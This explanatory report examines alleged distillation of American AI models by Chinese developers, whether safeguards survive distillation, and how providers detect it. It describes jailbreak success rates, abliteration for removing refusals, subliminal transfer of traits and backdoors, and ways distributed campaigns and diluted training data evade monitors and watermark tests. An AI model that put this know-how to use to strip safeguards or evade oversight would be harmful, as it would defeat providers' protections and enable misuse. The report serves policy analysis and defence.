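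Even so, if only a tenth of the lowest estimate for Alibaba's spring traffic was usable, the company got 29 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. Lambert accepted in February that such amounts could "meaningfully improve" post-training, but he didn't consider distillation crucial, because fitting another model's outputs into a training pipeline is difficult and sometimes makes the student model worse. He thought the 150,000 exchanges then attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of eighty times as many in two weeks, so that judgement no longer covers the alleged amount.

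### The main reason, or one factor among several

The strongest claim comes from an unnamed US official, who told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both statements appear in AsiaOne's reprint of the Reuters story, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The official may have seen secret intelligence, and the insiders may want credit for their colleagues' work, but neither side gave figures.

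A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because a Chinese team can get an American model's answer to a difficult question once and reuse it as often as it likes. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. A company that can't buy enough chips to generate its own synthetic data can pay an American provider to generate it instead. Lambert thinks it's much easier to get around a ban on API access than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips.

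In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman treat distillation as a serious threat to American security and call for sanctions on the companies involved. But they call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" and write that Chinese companies also make real advances of their own. They worry that distillation makes Chinese developers look more capable of independent progress than they are. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap," when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missile production. They argue for sanctions on the grounds that distillation campaigns cost very little and currently have few consequences for the companies, which doesn't depend on distillation being the main cause of Chinese progress.

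Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, most of the improvement from post-training came from fine-tuning, so good examples from a stronger model were valuable. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of that improvement. He thinks examples from a stronger model still help a lot when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and a Chinese laboratory has little material of its own.

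Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese progress would not suffer massively if developers lost access to frontier models. He accepts that a model needs some initial success before reinforcement learning can improve it. But he says a developer can get this by having its own model attempt each problem many times and fine-tuning it on the correct answers, which is slower but works. In his experience, the harder problems are building varied training tasks, checking answers reliably and preventing the model from cheating, and a stock of Claude's answers doesn't solve these. He cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without a teacher model. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Millidge has practical experience with the method but may also have an interest in defending it.

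His argument is strongest for large, well-pretrained models, and weaker for small ones such as the 8-billion-parameter agents of Raoof and colleagues.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks distillation makes up for China's lack of a data industry. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire engineers, scientists and other professionals, who write and grade training examples. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and found no comparable industry. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese data suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor. Millidge similarly says that American companies distill from human experts, while Chinese companies distill from American models. Both think China could build a data industry if it had to, since it has plenty of experts and the business is not technically difficult. Xu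 therefore expects that a cut in access to American models would set Chinese developers back only temporarily.

He also expected independent laboratories such as Moonshot to depend on distillation much more than those inside large technology companies, which can use data from their other businesses. This looks weaker now that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of by far the largest distillation campaign, though Xiaomi, another large company, had the smallest total in the same report. Alibaba's heavy use doesn't prove dependence, because it can afford to collect data it doesn't need.

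Part of this dispute may have no answer, because the separate gains from distillation and other training don't add up to the total gain. Raoof and colleagues raised their 8B model's average score from 2.7% to 21.7% by distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning. Distillation directly added 12.4 of the 19 points. But reinforcement learning without distillation added only 0.9 points, so one could also credit distillation with the remaining 18.1. Its share is 65% by one method and 95% by the other, even in a controlled experiment. Both figures would probably be much lower for a model such as R1, which had a stronger starting point.

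### Which teachers came early enough

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that the company had trained it on outputs from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Xinmei Shen, 2026) objected that he had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

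| Student | Possible teacher | Days between the two releases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 37 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 148 |

When Fable 5 went on sale, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, Moonshot must already have finished nearly all of K3's pretraining and probably much of its reinforcement learning. It could still have added some of Fable 5's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, but Lambert concludes that Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3 or GLM-5.2. Older Claude models are much more plausible teachers. Opus 4.5 came out almost eight months before K3, which left ample time to collect its answers and train on them.

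The dates fit the accusation much better for K3.1 Pro than for K3, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Fable 5's release. Moonshot therefore had time to distill Fable 5, but the dates don't show that it did.

Much of the largest reported traffic also came too late to explain the progress that Chinese developers had made by the summer. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges for Moonshot from May to July, and any in the second half of July came after K3's announcement. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July were probably too late for V4, which was already out by the middle of that month. The late traffic would instead benefit models that came out in the autumn or haven't come out yet.

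On this evidence, distillation is more likely one important factor than the main reason for the narrowing gap. It probably saves Chinese developers a lot of time and money in post-training, especially for coding agents, where they were behind and Claude was unusually strong. They still had to do the pretraining and most of the reinforcement learning themselves. The largest uncertainty is how much slower those steps would have been with worse examples to start from.

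### What a cut in access could show

Two recent essays consider what would happen to Chinese progress if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers get from their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. The American contributions include distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and everyday help from American coding models. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that if Chinese progress follows American releases, a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. It also notes that nobody yet measures what proportion of a new model's ability comes from American models. A slowdown would test all these American contributions at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of distillation.

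A sudden loss of API access would be a better test, ideally one that affected some Chinese developers much more than others. Analysts could then compare how the two groups' progress changed. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year. Suppose this fell to 8 after a cut-off, a drop of 5.8, while the rate of a developer that had never relied on American outputs fell by only 2 for unrelated reasons. The remaining 3.8 points a year would be an estimate of distillation's contribution. ByteDance and Tencent, which the US agencies' advisory doesn't name, might serve as the comparison, unless they have also been distilling undetected.

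Analysts should also compare the slowdown across skills. If distillation matters a lot, the slowdown should be largest in the agentic coding and tool use that the campaigns targeted, and small in fields where Claude and GPT refuse to answer. Xu's account predicts a slowdown that ends once Chinese companies have built up a supply of human data. If Millidge is right, any slowdown should be hard to detect.

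Anthropic's new defences may already have started such an experiment, since the company reports that they have cut what distillers collect by 90% or more. But the results would take months to appear, because developers can keep training on answers they have already saved. They can also switch to another provider or to open-weight teachers, and if that works, the experiment would show only that they didn't need Claude in particular. The results would also be hard to interpret because, according to AsiaOne, the US announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause could be a shortage of compute as easily as a shortage of Claude's answers.

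## Do a model's safeguards carry over to a model trained on its outputs?

American companies and officials object to distillation partly on safety grounds. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that keep people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the White House alleged intent in its April memo, claiming that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Anthropic's claim could be true even of a distiller who ignores safety.

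### How a distilled model ends up without safeguards

First, refusals may never enter the student's training data. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected in February targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and the sample prompt it published has Claude act as an expert data analyst. Nothing in such requests calls for a refusal. If Claude did refuse one, a distiller who keeps only correct answers, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1, would discard the refusal. The student then learns to do the work without any examples of when to decline it.

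Fine-tuning can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. This is only the default outcome, since a developer can add its own safety training afterwards.

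Other safeguards operate outside the model. American providers run separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and they close the accounts of people who keep making such requests. A student model can't learn these safeguards from Claude's text, however much of it the distiller collects. The distiller can build filters for its own online service, but they won't stop misuse by someone who downloads the weights and runs the model independently.

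Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing a leading Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in compute. But safeguards can also be removed from American open-weight models, including those that weren't distilled from another company's model, so distillation makes the problem worse only if it makes open-weight models more capable.

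### Tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several models from companies accused of distillation. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

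Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that it refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It was harder to hijack than the other open-weight models tested, though easier than the American models. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than Claude or GPT-5.5.

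CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. The tests measured hacking skill, and the American models ran with their filters off, so the results don't compare the two countries' safeguards.

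The most worrying results concern GLM-5.3, which CAISI in September called the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but anyone can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3 because its weights are public.

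### Why these gaps don't show that distillation was the cause

In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Claude and GPT-5.5 with their providers' filters on, as customers get them, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no filters. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with each model, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models from their weights. The American models in that test included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so filters may not explain the whole gap.

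Chinese developers may also put less work into safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models from nine Chinese companies and could match published safety results to only 31. The companies may test privately. But if safety is a low priority for them, their models would have weak refusals even without any American training data.

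The differences between Chinese models support the same conclusion. The US agencies' September advisory names both Zhipu and DeepSeek as having distilled American models, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks fairly well and DeepSeek's R1-0528 hardly at all. Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay evidently achieved little, but it makes it less likely that Zhipu was deliberately removing safeguards.

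Isolating the effect of distillation requires training the same student model on answers from different teacher models and comparing the results. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the accused companies' models, but researchers have run it on smaller ones.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the experimenters told a teacher, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats.

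Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, θ₀. In simplified form, suppose training has moved the teacher a small distance to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction that produces the liking for cats. On any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about εJΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs change with each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first training step is proportional to εJᵀJΔ. The part of that step that points along Δ is proportional to

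Δᵀ(εJᵀJΔ) = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, even if the prompt is about numbers. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different and Δ has no particular meaning for it.

If subliminal learning strictly required both models to share a starting point, Claude's traits could hardly reach Kimi or GLM through it, since their developers pretrain their own models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this requirement, reporting no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

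In a larger study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions to the condition. They trained thousands of small student models on number sequences and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control model did.

| Student's relation to its teacher | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
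|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they updated all of a model's weights, which is evidence that it is not an artefact of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

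### Caution and recklessness in ordinary answers

Distillers collect worked solutions, which leave much more room than random numbers for a teacher's habits to show. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran the experiment closest to commercial distillation. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions and the original answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained students on each teacher's answers and put them in workplace scenarios where the most effective option carried a stated risk of harming someone. The table shows how often each model avoided that option.

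| Model | Harm-accepting version or teacher | Original version or teacher | Harm-avoiding version or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (the teacher itself) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite is an IBM model, so the attitude transferred from one model family to another. About 2% of the tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the effect. At these tokens, the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". The effect persisted when another model rewrote the answers. Later safety training had mixed results. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the students more cautious, though those with the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those with the original one. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made all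 the students much less cautious. The attitude transferred more weakly and less consistently when the teacher was a Mistral model.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests. This is weak evidence on whether refusals transfer, because the two Qwen teachers complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rate (5.5% and 5% on one benchmark).

Refusals are probably harder to pass on than a general attitude, because a model shows them only on certain prompts. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested an extreme case, using teachers that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text, which is mainly what an API customer has, inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit substantially more. Teachers can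 also pass on more when they share a base model with the student, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that even new capabilities and backdoors can then transfer subliminally.

A cautious teacher may well make its student more cautious. In Tang and Yen's experiment, students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary assistants and got mixed results. The distilled models leaked private information in 50% of cases under one kind of attack, against 97% for the ordinary assistants, but produced slightly more toxic text and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often.

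A developer can also distil a model's safeguards on purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, and it picked up the teacher's safety behaviour without becoming so overcautious. That method needs the teacher's scores for the student's own text, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell. But a distiller could send Claude harmful requests and train on the refusals. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers about Chinese politics, which suggests that companies do collect cautious answers when they want them.

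Anthropic's prediction is therefore right for filters, and plausible for refusals if the distiller adds no safety training of its own. The White House's claim that distillers deliberately strip out safeguards has much less support. The experiments give no reason to think that training on Claude's answers makes a student model less safe than training on equally useful answers from another source.

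### Marginal risk

Wildeford and Bearman worry that weakly safeguarded Chinese models will also lower standards in the United States. Several AI companies decide whether to release a model by its "marginal risk", the harm it would add to what people can already do with other models. Suppose a new American model without safeguards would raise the number of successful cyberattacks from 100 a year to 130, a marginal risk of 30 attacks. If a Chinese model has already raised the number to 125, the same American model adds only five, and its developer can justify releasing it with weaker protection. The next developer can then count that model among those already available.

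They add that companies have less reason to pay for safeguards if a competitor can copy the model without them, and that the most permissive product may win customers.

But marginal-risk reasoning is sometimes sound. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, refusing the same help to everyone else may prevent few attacks and hinder defenders. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) uses an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people securing their systems.

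The argument for weakening safeguards because people can already download similar abilities is weakest for new frontier models, which matter most. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tasks, so a new frontier model still adds abilities that nobody can download. The gap was six to ten months for models released in 2025, so companies can now make this argument sooner after a release. Wildeford and Bearman don't name an American company that has weakened its safeguards for this reason.

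Their argument also applies to any capable Chinese model with weak safeguards, whether or not its developer used distillation. Distillation matters to the argument only insofar as it makes those models more capable.

A company that reasons this way also needs to know how dangerous the available models are, and governments have been slow to publish this information. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The Kimi K3 assessment, by contrast, came out a week after Moonshot announced the model and before the model's weights were due to be released.

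## Can a provider detect distillation, during or after the fact?

A provider can look for distillation while someone is collecting its model's answers, or after a competitor releases a model that may have learned from them. Traffic records can show who collected the answers, but usually not what they did with them. Tests of a finished model can show whose text it learned from, but not how the developer got that text.

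### What a provider can see

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, sorts the available clues to distillation into four kinds.

| Kind of clue | Examples | Effect of a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | requests for training data, reasoning traces or grades | the prompts still reach the provider |
| Identity | email address, payment card, age of the account | the provider sees the reseller's details |
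| Network | IP address, distance from the registered address | the provider sees the reseller's servers |
| Behaviour | volume, templates repeated across accounts, quick moves to new models | other customers' requests blur the pattern |

The US agencies' September advisory is more specific. It tells providers to look for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and for groups of accounts whose activity rises and falls together, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic also has classifiers that look for attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning.

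However, a provider does not see all of its model's traffic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models. CNAS points out that if a distiller splits its requests between a developer's own API and two cloud services, each company sees only part of the campaign.

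### Why one request reveals so little

A distiller who asks Claude to solve an equation step by step sends the same text as a student doing homework. *DistillGuard* notes that the API cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one. Detectors therefore look at many requests together.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes PRADA, an early detector from 2019, as a monitor of consecutive queries. PRADA compares the distribution of those queries with that of ordinary use and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. This can work against a distiller with one account, who has to send requests at a conspicuous rate to finish quickly, but it works badly when hundreds of accounts share the task and each looks like an ordinary customer. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies a similar comparison to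 a whole window of traffic, which may come from one account or many.

### Most of the accounts a detector flags may be innocent

Distillers are rare among a large provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly other customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are a distiller's fraudulent accounts, and its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 of the distiller's accounts and 99,750 others.

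| Hypothetical accounts | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distiller's | 25,000 | 22,500 |
| Honest | 9,975,000 | 99,750 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 122,250 |

Only 18% of the flagged accounts belong to the distiller. If the provider closed them all, it would shut out more than four honest customers for every distiller account. The advisory suggests quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

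Linking accounts makes detection much more accurate. Suppose the provider uses payment and network records to sort the same accounts into groups of ten, each with a single owner, and investigates a group only if the detector flags at least five of its accounts. The provider would probably catch all 2,500 of the distiller's groups. An honest group would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of five or more false alarms, so the provider would probably investigate none of the 997,500 honest groups.

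This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms on honest accounts are independent. A class of students may all ask about the same problem the night before a deadline, and a company may run one script from several accounts. Linked accounts also aren't necessarily being used for distillation, since a reseller's accounts may share a payment card and mostly serve ordinary customers.

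### Finding a campaign from its prompts alone

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied what a provider can do without payment or network records that link the accounts. Khilar replaced some of the users in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with 50 simulated distillation accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user. Khilar then looked for groups of accounts whose prompts were unusually similar in subject.

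Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing. On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design the system, monitors that judged groups of accounts caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, 94 to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An alarm is therefore a good place to start an investigation, but it doesn't give the provider a full list of accounts to close.

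These results come from small populations, in which the distiller controlled 14 to 50% of the accounts. When that share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The distiller in the hypothetical above controls 0.25% of the accounts.

The system also detects coordination in general. When Khilar simulated honest customers testing a model on GSM8K from three or ten accounts, they set off the alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as distillers did. There is a mathematical reason why a better algorithm can't fully solve this. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some honest group sends prompts with exactly the same statistical pattern as the campaign. A detector that raises false alarms in at most a fraction α of honest weeks must then satisfy

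probability of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the provider can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. This limit applies to any method that uses only the prompts. It matters most when a company forwards requests from its own users, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, because those prompts are ordinary ones.

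Monitoring can still be useful when it catches no one, because evading it can make distillation less effective. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign gave. Comparing prompts also works well alongside other records. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might know from shared payment details, Khilar could find 96 to 100% of them this way. That test used idealised thresholds and assumed the provider knew the campaign's size, so a real search would probably do worse.

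### Watermarks, and the trace they leave in a student

To prove afterwards that a model learned from its text, a provider can give the text a watermark, or hidden statistical pattern, in advance. In a simple version, a secret key and the preceding few tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours green ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and G of the T tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

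z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 green ones. A text with 550 has a z-score of 3.2, and fewer than one in a thousand unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

Claude's watermark changes only the source of randomness in word choice, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". Claude uses a number derived from the key and the preceding words, so its choices still look random to anyone without the key. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and Anthropic adopted it to comply with the European Union's rules on labelling AI-generated content.

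A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint form of the same pattern, which researchers call radioactivity. If a student's text is 51% green, a verifier would need about 24,000 tokens to distinguish this from chance at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In practice it takes many more, because the student has learned the pattern only for sequences of words that occurred in its training text. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermark Basins* that the existing test for radioactivity, which Tom Sander and colleagues published in 2024, often fails.

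The new test, from researchers at Meta, looks for the watermark's effect on learning instead of counting tokens. The verifier asks the suspect model about 1,900 mathematics problems and gives its answers to a small "probe" model that has never trained on watermarked text. For each answer, the verifier computes the change in the probe's parameters that would make the probe more likely to write that answer. The average of these changes is a direction that represents what a model would learn from the suspect's text. The verifier then does the same with text the teacher wrote under its real key and text it wrote under 999 decoy keys never used for customers.

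All these directions are similar at first because all the text is about mathematics. The verifier therefore removes the components that ordinary models have in common and measures how closely the rest of the suspect's direction matches each key's. The result is a rank:

p = (1 + number of decoy keys that match at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of decoy keys)

If the suspect model never learned from watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any of the 999 decoys, so it would rank first in only one test in a thousand.

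Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 distilled students for each watermark setting, trained from 24 starting models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. The table shows how many students each test detected.

| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | False-positive rate | 2024 test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 52% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 29% | 79% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 45% |

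They attribute most of the misses to students that had failed to learn the task, which would make the test hard to evade without losing the benefit of distillation. But the test also missed students that had learned the task. Students made from the Qwen3-8B base model solved 87% of GSM8K, yet with the three-token watermark the new test detected only 24% of them at the stricter false-positive rate.

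### What happens to the trace after more training

Reinforcement learning left the trace almost intact, and the new test still found at least 93% of students at a false-positive rate of 1%. Storing the model's weights at lower precision also made little difference, as long as the model remained usable. But after further supervised fine-tuning on unmarked text, the new test found only 1 to 16% of students. The older test did somewhat better in most of these cases.

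A test that used these students' weights and the exact text they had trained on still detected the watermark in 82 to 100% of them. A provider could try this on an open-weight model such as Kimi, since its own logs contain the answers it sent. The provider would first have to know which accounts belonged to the distiller, so good traffic records also make the later test stronger.

Dilution is probably a bigger obstacle in real cases. The new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's training examples carried the watermark, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when 75% did. A large developer that mixes Claude's answers with text from its own models, human experts and open datasets could easily bring the watermarked share below 10%. The verifier also has to test the student on the subject it was distilled on. Students distilled on mathematics showed almost no trace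 when Chang and colleagues tested them on code or ordinary conversation.

Code may be hard to watermark. Anthropic says that code usually carries less of its watermark because a program often allows only one correct next token. Comments in the code leave more choice, as would written-out reasoning. Chang and colleagues distilled only mathematics, so their experiments don't show how well the test works on coding agents, which distillers are said to want most.

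The largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported also came before its watermark. It announced the watermark in August 2026, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the older models to which it has since added one. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba took place between May and July, so the watermark can't show whether Alibaba trained on them. The watermark may be more useful for models that come out in 2027.

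### Similar style, shared errors and models that call themselves Claude

Without a watermark, a provider can compare how two models write. Anthropic notes that commercial AI detectors look for habits common in AI writing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". A student model may well pick up such habits, but so may a model whose developer bought examples from the same contractors or trained on web pages full of AI writing. Chang and colleagues also mention dataset inference, a 2021 method that needs no watermark and tests whether a suspect model shares private knowledge of the victim's training data.

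Shared mistakes can be stronger evidence of distillation than shared correct answers, because there are more ways to be wrong, but models trained on similar web text also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models both fail the same 200 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, and choose the same wrong option 110 times. Random guessing would produce about 67 matches. But if unrelated models typically match 100 times, the suspected copy has only ten extra matches, which could easily be chance. A useful comparison therefore needs several control models of similar ability, preferably ones released before the alleged teacher.

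A model calling itself Claude is even weaker evidence, because it may have learned the name from web text, as DeepSeek's models may have learned ChatGPT's. Suppose 30% of models distilled from Claude sometimes called themselves Claude, compared with 20% of models exposed to Claude only through web text that mentioned it or included its answers. An observer who had put the probability of distillation at 50% should then raise it to 60% after seeing a model call itself Claude.

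The name would be stronger evidence if the finished assistant used it but the developer's base model didn't, because that would point to the post-training data. Even then, the developer might have used a public dataset that someone else had made with Claude. If the assistant reproduced a long, unpublished passage from Claude's answers to a particular account, that would be much better evidence, since neither the web nor a shared habit would explain the match.

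### Comparing records between companies

Providers could detect more distillation by sharing what they observe, particularly when a distiller splits its traffic among them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. By June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also begun to organise sharing among its members, though CNAS noted that Elon Musk's xAI was not a member.

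CNAS gives two legal reasons why companies hesitate to share information. Antitrust law makes competitors cautious, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what an American provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how far this covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account details, network addresses and patterns of behaviour, without the text of the messages. The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, also calls for "effective information-sharing", but SecureWorld points out that it doesn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would get.

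CNAS proposes a shared database of prompt hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Technology companies already use a database like this to recognise terrorist material without sending it to each other. If two providers found the same suspicious hash, they would know they might be facing the same campaign. But an ordinary hash changes completely when a single word changes, and Anthropic describes distillers sending many variations of a prompt. The database would therefore need hashes that stay similar when the texts are similar, and these reveal more about what customers wrote.

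### What an outside verifier would need

An auditor checking a claim about traffic would need a random sample of the flagged requests, the records that link the accounts, and the evidence that ties them to a particular company. The sample should include requests from accounts that the provider suspected and then cleared. The auditor should also run the detector on known honest customers, such as companies that test models at scale, because the false-alarm rate largely determines what share of flagged accounts are guilty.

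To run a watermark test, a verifier needs access to the suspect model, the provider's key, and text that the teacher has written under the real and decoy keys. Only the provider can produce that text, and it has an interest in the result. It could reduce this problem by depositing the key with a third party before the suspect model comes out, and by naming the subject and the false-positive rate in advance. Otherwise it could keep testing until it got a positive result. Testing ten innocent models on five subjects each, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, has about a 5% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

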